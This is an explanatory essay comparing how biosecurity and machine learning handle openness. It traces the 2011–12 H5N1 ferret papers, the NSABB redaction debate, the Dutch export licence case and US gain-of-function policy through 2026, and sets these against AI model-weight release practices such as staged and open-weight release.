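# Why AI safety and biosafety developed different attitudes to openness

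## What openness means in biology and in machine learning

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on life-science research, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave certain details out of two papers on modified bird flu viruses. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and at first released only smaller versions of it. Biology and machine learning then developed different approaches to openness. Governments and research funders came to review risky biological experiments before they begin, while journals hardly ever reject a paper as too dangerous. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, the argument has mostly been about whether developers should let anyone download their finished models.

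### Dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

Research is dual-use if the people doing it mean well but others could use the results to cause harm. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) traces the term to physics, where it meant technology with both civilian and military uses. A 2004 report by the US National Research Council gave the term its present meaning in biology.

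Read literally, "dual use" covers nearly everything biologists do. The NSABB therefore proposed a narrower category in 2007, dual-use research of concern (DURC), as Rappert recounts in *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). DURC is life-science work that one can "reasonably" expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply, with serious consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Imperiale and Casadevall credit this definition with keeping whole areas, such as cancer research and immunology, free of extra review. But they also think it works badly in practice, because deciding what one can reasonably anticipate takes a risk assessment beyond most scientists, reviewers and editors. Sam Weiss Evans objects instead that the category is drawn around known pathogens, which leaves the least scrutiny where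 new dangers are likely to appear (*When All Research Is Dual Use*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2022).

The term DURC is still common in the literature, but in July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its DURC rules with a policy on "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and much of it is harmless, such as the engineering of microbes to make human insulin. The new policy bars federal funding for experiments that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. The possible harms it lists include an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information.

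Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a worker's infection or an unintended release, while biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosecurity to cover the information, skills and data needed to handle organisms, as well as the organisms themselves. The two overlap a good deal in a laboratory, since access controls and inventories serve both.

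Withholding a paper may hinder a malicious reader, but it does little to prevent an accident, which can happen in the laboratory that does the work whether or not anyone reads the results. It can still prevent some accidents, because publication can lead other laboratories to repeat a risky experiment. This difference matters because the debate has shifted from biosecurity to biosafety, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) already observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*. They gave the reasons in a later article: no new attacks followed the anthrax letters of 2001, investigators attributed those letters to an insider at a US government laboratory, and government laboratories then had a series of safety lapses. People who worry most about accidents therefore have good reason to review the experiment before the manuscript.

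Machine learning has no equally settled pair of terms for accidents and misuse. "AI safety" usually covers both, along with the possibility that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### What there is to release

A biologist can separately release a paper, the data behind it, a genetic sequence, or a physical sample of the organism. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new botulinum toxin published their papers but kept the toxin's sequence out of the public repository. Other laboratories later tested strains of the bacterium that makes it.

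For a long time, the controls applied almost entirely to samples. Before 2001, Rappert notes, Western proposals for preventing misuse centred on the movement of pathogens and access to them, and the first US laws after the anthrax letters tightened those same physical controls. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that information is increasingly the greater security concern. They add that a would-be misuser may still lack money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't get from a written description.

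Machine-learning researchers can release a paper, code, training data, or the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with the code that defines the model's structure, they determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Model weights do not fit neatly into biology's division between information and material. A file of weights is information and costs almost nothing to copy, but it is also the working model, so it is more like a live culture than a paper describing one. The largest models need more computing power than a household machine offers, which limits who can run them. But Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that once a model can be downloaded, its developer can hardly track misuse, and users can more easily weaken or remove safety controls such as content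 filters.

A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more of an AI system:

- the weights and other parameters, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
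- enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Releases fall short on the third item. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required account of the data. This matters to both sides of the safety argument because outsiders can use and modify an open-weight model, for good or ill, but cannot fully see how its developers made it.

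There are also many positions between secrecy and a free download. Solaiman, who wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, sets out six:

| Level of access | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access to the system, and perhaps no knowledge that it exists |
| Staged | Successive releases, with time between them to study risks |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app |
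| Cloud-based | Requests from the user's own programs to the developer's servers, sometimes with limited customisation |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component |
| Fully open | Every component, including the training data |

The levels are not strictly separate. Staging describes a schedule more than a kind of access, and a developer may open the code for running a model while keeping its weights private. Still, the range is wide, and unlike a printed paper, hosted and cloud-based access let the developer monitor how people use the model and cut off individual users.

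### The groups within each field

To speak of the "culture" of biology or of AI is to run together people with different jobs.

Most biologists seldom have reason to think about weapons. Evans describes drug-discovery researchers who had worked for years on software for predicting toxicity and considered its misuse only when the organisers of a security conference invited them to speak about it. "We are not trained to consider it," they wrote afterwards. Journal editors were not much better prepared. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article, describes a survey of life-science journals that drew 155 responses. Only 7.7% of those journals had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and one editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term.

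Biosafety officers have responsibility and authority for an institution's safety programme. Many also have security duties, but spend less time on them. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed US professionals in this line of work. Of the 445 who answered questions about their roles, 306 had both biosafety and biosecurity duties, 92 had only biosafety duties and 14 had only biosecurity duties. About 70% spent at least three quarters of their time on biosafety. The sample probably overrepresents people who focus on biosafety, since Gillum and colleagues recruited through a biosafety association and a contact list for institutional biosafety committees.

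Biosecurity specialists, who study weapons, terrorism and the misuse of knowledge, often work outside the laboratory, in government, universities and policy institutes. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked for cuts to the bird flu papers. Arguments about releasing AI models therefore often have their closest counterpart in biosecurity, even when people call it "biosafety". Some laboratory scientists also work on biosecurity. Imperiale and Casadevall, for example, are microbiologists who sat on the NSABB for its first nine years.

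Machine-learning researchers disagree about their responsibilities to the public. Solaiman cites a survey of researchers who work on language, in which about half thought professionals were ethically responsible for later misuse of a system they had released.

Company laboratories build most of the largest models and have products to sell, but they disagree about openness. Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) reported that Meta and IBM argued for degrees of openness while OpenAI and Anthropic warned of its dangers. Their positions also change. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks.

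AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some work at those companies and others at universities or non-profits. Researchers can be concerned about safety without wanting to keep all weights private. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting.

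### Where each field started

Biology began with publication as the norm. Lewis and colleagues observe that funders increasingly require researchers to put their data in the public domain, and that universities seldom grant tenure for papers the candidate chose not to publish. Researchers publish their findings in journals and deposit genetic sequences in public databases. This openness can bring large benefits quickly. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* cites Chinese researchers' rapid sharing of the genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, as an example of the exchange that made the pandemic's scientific advances possible.

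US policy took the same position. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, held that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where the government did need to control research, it was to classify it. Imperiale and Casadevall describe the result as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between except export controls. A US official worried about a finished biology paper therefore had roughly two options, whereas Solaiman counts six for an AI model.

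Machine learning researchers routinely posted papers as preprints, before peer review, and shared their code alongside. Much of biology adopted preprints later. In 2017, *Preprinting Microbiology* still described them as a novel venue that needed screening for dual-use research. Machine learning also inherited the customs of software, where programmers had long given away finished products under open-source licences. But software has an equally old proprietary tradition, so a company that keeps its model weights private is following a normal practice in its industry. An academic biologist who publishes a finding but withholds the sequence behind it, by contrast, is making a conspicuous exception.

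According to Solaiman, who examined systems announced between 2018 and 2022, developers tended towards openness until GPT-2. Restricted access then became more common, especially for powerful models from large companies. Groups founded on openness released their models more openly, and EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, released every component.

### Closed biology, open AI?

The record does not support the superficial impression that biology learned to be cautious about openness while AI shares everything.

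Almost all biology research is published without any restriction on security grounds. Rappert reports that after the journals of the American Society for Microbiology adopted guidelines on security review in 2003, they sent only 3 manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 to additional biosecurity reviewers. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. These figures include only the cases that editors noticed, and there may have been more. Rappert finds the figures remarkable, given the billions of dollars that the United States had put into biodefence research after 2001.

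The most capable AI models are mostly not available for download. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. On these numbers, open-weight models match a given level of capability within months, though the true lag could be longer because companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

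### Three points of comparison

Neither field is simply open or closed, so it is more useful to ask what each restriction covers, at what stage of the work it applies, and who imposes it.

In the bird flu case, a government advisory board recommended cutting details from two manuscripts after the experiments were done but before publication. The board could only advise, and others made the decision. With GPT-2, OpenAI withheld the full model after training it, and OpenAI alone decided when to release it.

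The US policy of 2026 restricts experiments through their funding. Review starts before a researcher applies for a federal grant and continues throughout the work. The researcher makes the first judgement, followed by a committee at the institution and then the funding agency, which takes advice from an independent review body. Journals have only a small role. The policy suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work.

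It also does not prohibit purely computational (in silico) research, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The restrictions on experiments apply once a researcher proposes to make such a design in the laboratory.

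## The H5N1 papers: reviewing a finished manuscript

In April 2002, a few months after the anthrax letters, a committee of the US National Academies began looking for ways to keep biological research from helping would-be weapon-makers without stopping the research. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, gave "dual use" its present meaning in biology. People in the field usually call it the Fink Report, after the committee's chairman, Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

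The committee described seven classes of experiment that it wanted informed scientists and doctors to discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a disease agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
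- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen to evade diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted institutions to catch such work at the proposal stage, because by the time there was a manuscript, the researchers might already have told colleagues about their results or presented them at meetings. Universities with federal money for genetic engineering already had safety committees, which would review proposals first and refer hard cases to a federal committee.

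For manuscripts, the committee relied on scientists and journals to govern themselves. It knew that publishing full methods could help a foreign weapons programme or a terrorist group. But cutting the methods would violate the norm that other scientists can challenge any experimental result. The committee also feared that a vague category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology would scare scientists away from biodefence.

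It also proposed a standing board of scientists and security experts, and in March 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services created one, the NSABB. The board would have up to 25 voting members, from fields including veterinary medicine and intelligence (HHS 2004). In 2007 the board proposed an oversight system for dual-use research. According to Rappert, it then waited more than four years for an official response.

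Shea (2007), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, reports that the health secretary consulted the board in 2005, before *Science* published the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The members unanimously judged that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked only for an accompanying editorial on biosecurity. So when the board reviewed the H5N1 papers in 2011, its only precedent was to clear such a paper for publication.

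### From Malta to the request for cuts

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By early 2012, about 59% of people with confirmed infections had died, although that figure leaves out any undiagnosed mild cases. Virologists wanted to know whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, to investigate this. The project had passed the reviews that existed at the time. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity. He said that the laboratory had upgraded its containment for the work and that "nobody told Fouchier that he had not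 complied with any particular rule". Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the code.

On 12 September 2011 Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. He called the result "very bad news", and at least three science journalists wrote about the talk. His team submitted a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted one to *Nature* that reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The work fell into at least two of the Fink committee's seven classes, transmissibility and host range.

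The journals, their reviewers and the US government noticed the potential for misuse, and in October the government asked the NSABB for advice. The board gave *Science* its answer orally on 30 November and in writing the next day, according to Bionity's *Science Editor-in-Chief Bruce Alberts on Publication of H5N1 Avian Influenza Research* (2011). Its recommendations became public on 20 December. The board wanted both journals to publish the general conclusion but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked the authors to explain the benefits of the work and the safety measures they had taken.

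The members were unanimous and later called their advice "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". Their explanation is among the official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

The advice was not binding. A colleague said Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, made his cooperation depend heavily on a written government plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them. In CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), the NSABB's chairman, Paul Keim, described the request to withhold details as a postponement that would allow a wider discussion and give vaccine and drug development a head start.

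### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that made highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on further work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The NSABB's members had discussed a moratorium on communicating the results of such experiments. They compared the situation to the 1970s, when biologists paused some genetic engineering until they had agreed on safety rules. Because the researchers paused the experiments themselves, their moratorium also reduced the chance of an accident. They later extended it until January 2013.

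The government's promised plan for sharing the details privately failed when it was first examined. On 16 and 17 February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both papers, in full and with the cuts. They then tried to work out who would qualify for the missing details, who would decide, and how to send them to laboratories across the world without a leak.

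The participants found no quick way to share the removed details with only selected people. National and international laws complicated any such scheme. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* also notes that one laboratory was in the Netherlands, one journal was international, and nobody was both able and willing to decide who should receive the information. The participants also doubted that the cuts would keep much secret, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

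The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health urgently needed the information. It preferred full publication, but only after a review of the safety and security questions and a campaign to explain the research to the public. It wanted the moratorium to continue until then.

### The March votes

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to read revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. NIH director Francis Collins and the health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

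NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the changes they described did not appear to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded that the data in Fouchier's revised paper were "immediately and directly enabling". They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

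The board also heard unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the field, which persuaded most members that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The majority feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate. The members also received a classified security briefing, whose contents remain secret.

The options had also changed. Everyone had chosen redaction in December, but officials had since judged it too difficult to carry out. According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, members now had to vote for full publication or none. Anyone who still preferred redaction had to give up either the benefits of publishing or the protection of the cuts. It is therefore hard to conclude from the 12 votes that those members had come to think the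 details harmless. The board itself wrote that the revised papers still raised dual-use concerns, and it urged the government to build the access system that the Geneva meeting had found impractical.

One member, Michael Osterholm, thought the meeting had been unfair. In a letter to NIH on 12 April, leaked to *Nature*, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, complained that the experts came mostly from the field under review and had an interest in the result. NIH had not invited the disinterested scientists he had suggested. Speakers claimed the papers would help surveillance, but he said nobody who did frontline surveillance was there. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had attended, even "useless", though he believed it had influenced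 many of his colleagues. He added that dropping redaction had only "kicked the can down the road", since more papers of the same kind would follow.

Osterholm still had concerns about Fouchier's paper after the revisions, so his account comes from someone unhappy with the result. The board said it consulted public health officials, flu experts, journal editors and security experts, but that doesn't fully answer his complaint, which was about which experts came. He also told *Nature* that he supported this kind of research, so opposition to the whole field cannot explain his letter.

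### How dangerous was the virus?

The two NSABB camps disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do, partly because of how he and others had described it.

In *Science versus Spin* (2012), Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist who had worked with government agencies on influenza, traced how public descriptions of Fouchier's virus changed. In September 2011, journalists at the Malta talk reported that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and one wrote that it killed ferrets that had caught it from ferrets in other cages. In November, Fouchier told a reporter that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". At a public panel on 29 February 2012, he said that no ferret had died after catching it through the air, and that "if anything, our data suggest that this virus spreads poorly".

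Fouchier blamed the press for the confusion and said he had presented the same facts in Malta and in the original manuscript. But Michael Imperiale, who had read that manuscript as a member of the NSABB, said the manuscript had led the board to believe that infection through the air was lethal. *Science* promised that the revised paper would state clearly that airborne infection was not lethal. The original manuscript remains confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was misleading or merely unclear.

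Sandman complained that experts on both sides chose their technical opinions to suit their position on publication. People who wanted the papers published tended to say that ferrets were a poor guide to human flu and that the death rate was exaggerated, while people who wanted them held back tended to say the reverse. Some supporters of publication even argued both that H5N1 was not very dangerous and that the papers were vital to prevent a catastrophic pandemic.

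It is unclear how much the clarification affected the vote. Seven board members spoke to *Science* after the February panel, and nearly all said they remained as concerned as before about publishing Fouchier's paper. A dangerous virus had gained a new host and a new way to spread, whether or not it killed the ferrets.

This episode is awkward for anyone who wants to review manuscripts for danger. The board depended on the authors for most of what it knew about the virus, and authors may change how they describe the danger between autumn and spring if they first want attention for their work and later want to calm fears about it.

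### The case for and against publishing

Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would help surveillance. If health workers knew which genetic changes to look for, they could spot a dangerous strain in birds or other animals before it reached many people. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university argued that "the experiment conducted here is going on in nature right now", and that withholding the result would therefore leave people ignorant of a natural threat. Alberts thought knowledge of the virus might also speed the development of treatments.

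*Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who wanted others to be able to extend Fouchier's findings and establish what controls the spread of H5N1. "Often the best experiments are done by scientific unknowns," he wrote, and a list of approved recipients would probably leave such people out. Such a list could also weaken checking, because the small group able to repeat an experiment may consist largely of the authors' friends and rivals.

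In their joint explanation, the NSABB's members accepted that scientists take pride in describing methods others can repeat, but they did not consider doing so "a responsible action" in this case. They feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" to develop a similar virus for harmful purposes, and that the resulting pandemic could be worse than the one in 1918. They did not say how likely this was, and based their argument on the size of the possible harm.

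The board also worried about accidents. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that it expected publication to draw more laboratories into work on these viruses, making an accidental release more likely. Supporters of publication hoped to reach new researchers with fresh ideas, and this objection applies to those same researchers.

The six dissenters disputed the surveillance argument. They argued that viruses in nature might not evolve as they had in the laboratory, so watching for these mutations could distract people from more important ones. They also argued that the existing surveillance system was too weak to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. A 2012 analysis by *Nature* similarly suggested that surveillance programmes needed other kinds of support before they could use such data.

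In 2018 Lewis and colleagues still described the arguments over publication as largely unresolved. One of those colleagues, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, returned to the case at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). By then H5N1 was circulating in cows as well as birds, and Gronvall partly blamed gaps in knowledge about the virus on how hard it had become to do research in the area.

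That is evidence, from one expert, that restrictions on research have drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the two papers improved surveillance. If anything, surveillance still had serious gaps more than a decade after both were published in full, which suggests that publishing them helped less than their supporters had hoped. Showing that the papers helped would require evidence that someone detected a dangerous strain earlier, or chose a better vaccine, because of what they contained.

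### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also had to satisfy the Dutch government. Dutch officials learned of his results from the debate in the United States, and many of them wanted to block publication. They had no law meant for that purpose, but they did have the European Union's export controls, which cover knowledge as well as goods when either could contribute to weapons. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, notes that officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available.

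The export rules exempt fundamental research. Fouchier said that his work was fundamental, though van der Bruggen noted that he had described it at other times as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Fouchier first planned to publish without a licence, for which he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

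The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to contest the principle. In September 2013 a district court upheld the licence requirement, citing among other things the state's duties to prevent the spread of weapons. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on procedural grounds, because the centre already had its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government maintained that the ruling left its export control system in place.

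Export law gave the Dutch government the power to refuse permission, which the NSABB lacked. But it was designed for things that cross borders, and it suits scientific results poorly. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers abroad could see it within minutes. Nobody had asked for a licence before the talk in Malta, where Fouchier announced his main result to a room that included journalists. He stopped discussing the disputed details in public only later.

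### Why the restrictions came too late

When the NSABB first read the manuscripts, the modified viruses already existed in the laboratories. Cutting text from the papers could not make them safer, and the Geneva group saw no purpose in destroying them because they might be useful for research. The board wanted the world to know the most striking finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so only the details were left to protect.

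Fouchier had already given his talk, and reviewers had read the papers. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University who thought that NIH should never have funded the work, said that much of the information was public and that someone would probably leak the rest. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told *Nature*. The Fink committee had warned of much the same problem in 2004. Kawaoka's paper made it worse, since two teams had now reached the same general conclusion by different routes, and a third might well do so without reading either paper.

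The attempt to keep the details secret then drew attention to them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* mentions a *New York Times* editorial about "an engineered doomsday". Lewis and colleagues argue that a public row over whether to release something shows malicious people which approaches experts fear most. It also rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations. A quiet rejection by a journal would have avoided some of this, but the journals had no way to share the details privately with flu researchers, and Fouchier had described the work in public before the board was involved.

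Stronger legal powers would have helped only partly, because even a compulsory review before publication would have begun after the experiment, and perhaps after the conference. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) listed compulsory federal review among Congress's options, but warned that such measures might reduce the number and quality of studies.

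The intervention delayed the papers by about half a year, which was part of what Keim had wanted, and forced Fouchier to state more clearly what his virus did. But it did not produce a lasting way to handle such manuscripts. At the 2025 workshop, Valda Vinson of *Science* said that editors still treated these cases one by one and that "we don't really have a good general solution".

In March 2012, the NSABB concluded that people should identify dual-use problems early in the research, rather than after the experiments, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". On the day the board's meeting opened, the US government released a policy that required federal agencies to assess proposals involving certain dangerous pathogens, including H5N1, for potential misuse.

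## Gain-of-function policy: deciding before the experiment

On 29 March 2012, the US government released a policy covering 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Federal agencies had to review the research they funded for projects that involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment, then agree with the scientists on ways to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, an agency could ask the scientists to remove details from their publications, classify the work, or withdraw its funding. The bird flu papers had shown how much a request to remove details depends on the goodwill of scientists and journals. An agency can refuse a grant without anyone's agreement, and before anyone has made the virus.

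In February 2013, a month after flu researchers ended their moratorium, the government announced further rules for work on certain pathogens. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell connects these rules with the bird flu controversy. The health department would fund attempts to make H5N1 spread between mammals only after a special review. A companion policy, released in September 2014, required universities, from September 2015, to look for dual-use projects in their own laboratories.

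### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that dozens of its staff in Atlanta might have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria. One of its laboratories had sent out samples of the bacteria, believing they were dead. Weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. The CDC then disclosed that a flu laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu strain with H5N1 and shipped it to another government laboratory, which expected only the mild strain.

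Nobody fell ill, and none of these accidents involved gain-of-function research. But they happened in some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country, which made it harder to argue that good containment would prevent a mistake with a more dangerous virus.

That July, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. Virologists formed their own group, Scientists for Science, which argued that laboratories could do such work safely under the existing rules. On 17 October the White House suspended new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent, or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It also asked scientists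 already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it.

The pause lasted until December 2017. The NSABB had advised in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra review, and the health department's 2017 framework followed that advice. The framework applied to experiments likely to produce an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that had been made more transmissible or virulent and would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. A department committee had to review any such project before NIH could fund it, and the department kept the members' names secret. The committee saw only a handful of projects in its first few years, perhaps because such experiments are rare or because NIH, which chose what to refer, referred too few.

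### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

In December 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, published an estimate of the risk in the journal *mBio*. They measured it per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory working for one year. Records from US laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens at the second-highest level of containment suggested about two accidental infections per thousand laboratory-years, or 0.2%. In simulations, the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak was between about 5% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year that work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic. They then multiplied this by the number of people such a pandemic might kill, and got an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is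 an average, since nobody would die in nearly every year, but very rarely tens of millions or more would.

Fouchier replied in the same journal that the general infection rate did not apply to his laboratory. His staff were vaccinated against H5N1 and worked in a purpose-built facility, with antiviral drugs and isolation ready for anyone who had an accident. Allowing for such precautions, he concluded that an infection from his work would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

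The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. But lowering the estimated risk by a further factor for each precaution is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and a single mistake can defeat several at once. The CDC staff who handled the anthrax samples took fewer precautions because they thought the bacteria were dead. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed a severe virus that spreads among people as pandemic flu does, which Fouchier's ferret virus may not have been. Their figures therefore apply to the most worrying kind of experiment, when it succeeds, and are little use for judging gain-of-function research in general.

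Neither calculation includes the benefits. Lipsitch has argued that scientists could learn most of what is useful by safer methods, such as comparing natural strains or testing single proteins instead of whole viruses. Many virologists answer that some questions, such as whether several changes together let a virus spread through the air, can only be studied with an intact virus and live animals. If they are right, a ban would leave those questions unanswered, and spending more on safety would not make up for the loss.

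### COVID-19 and the politics of review

Until 2020 this was mainly an argument among scientists and security specialists. The pandemic brought in elected politicians, who wanted to know where the virus had come from. Some people think it reached humans from wild or farmed animals, and others think it came out of a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified the disease, but no one has settled the question.

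Knowing the origin of COVID-19 would settle less of the gain-of-function dispute than the prominence of the question suggests. Proof of a laboratory accident would not show that anyone had enhanced the virus, because laboratory workers can also catch unaltered viruses. Proof of an animal origin would not change the record of laboratory infections on which Lipsitch and Inglesby relied.

But the argument did change what politicians demanded. The United States had helped fund studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, but concern about the studies helped bring about the new US rules of 2024. NIH had both paid for disputed research and decided which projects needed special review. Anyone who distrusted NIH therefore had a reason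 to want someone else to do the reviewing, and to want limits on American money for foreign laboratories.

The NSABB had meanwhile been revising the rules, and its 2022 draft would have extended review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times*. COVID-19 had shown that a virus can devastate the world even if it kills only a small share of the people it infects. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, objected that the proposals were "so vaguely written" that they might cover the kind of research behind the Ebola vaccine. She told Zimmer and Mueller (2023) that the government lacked the technical capacity for so much oversight. Others thought the board was too timid and wanted an independent agency.

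The White House released a narrower version in May 2024. It brought dual-use research of concern and research on potential pandemic pathogens under one policy, with stricter review for the latter. Lipsitch gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance. He was disappointed, though, that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

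The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Lipsitch supported the order cautiously. Other experts called it vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

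The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late. The next day Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious disease institute for decades, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee for questioning about the pandemic. He declined to answer dozens of questions, invoking his constitutional right against self-incrimination (Associated Press, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*, 2026). Restrictions have also spread to work that involves no enhancement. That October, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned its members from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers told a reporter that the ban was at odds with the programme's mission (SEJ, *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*, 2026).

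### The projects suspended in 2025

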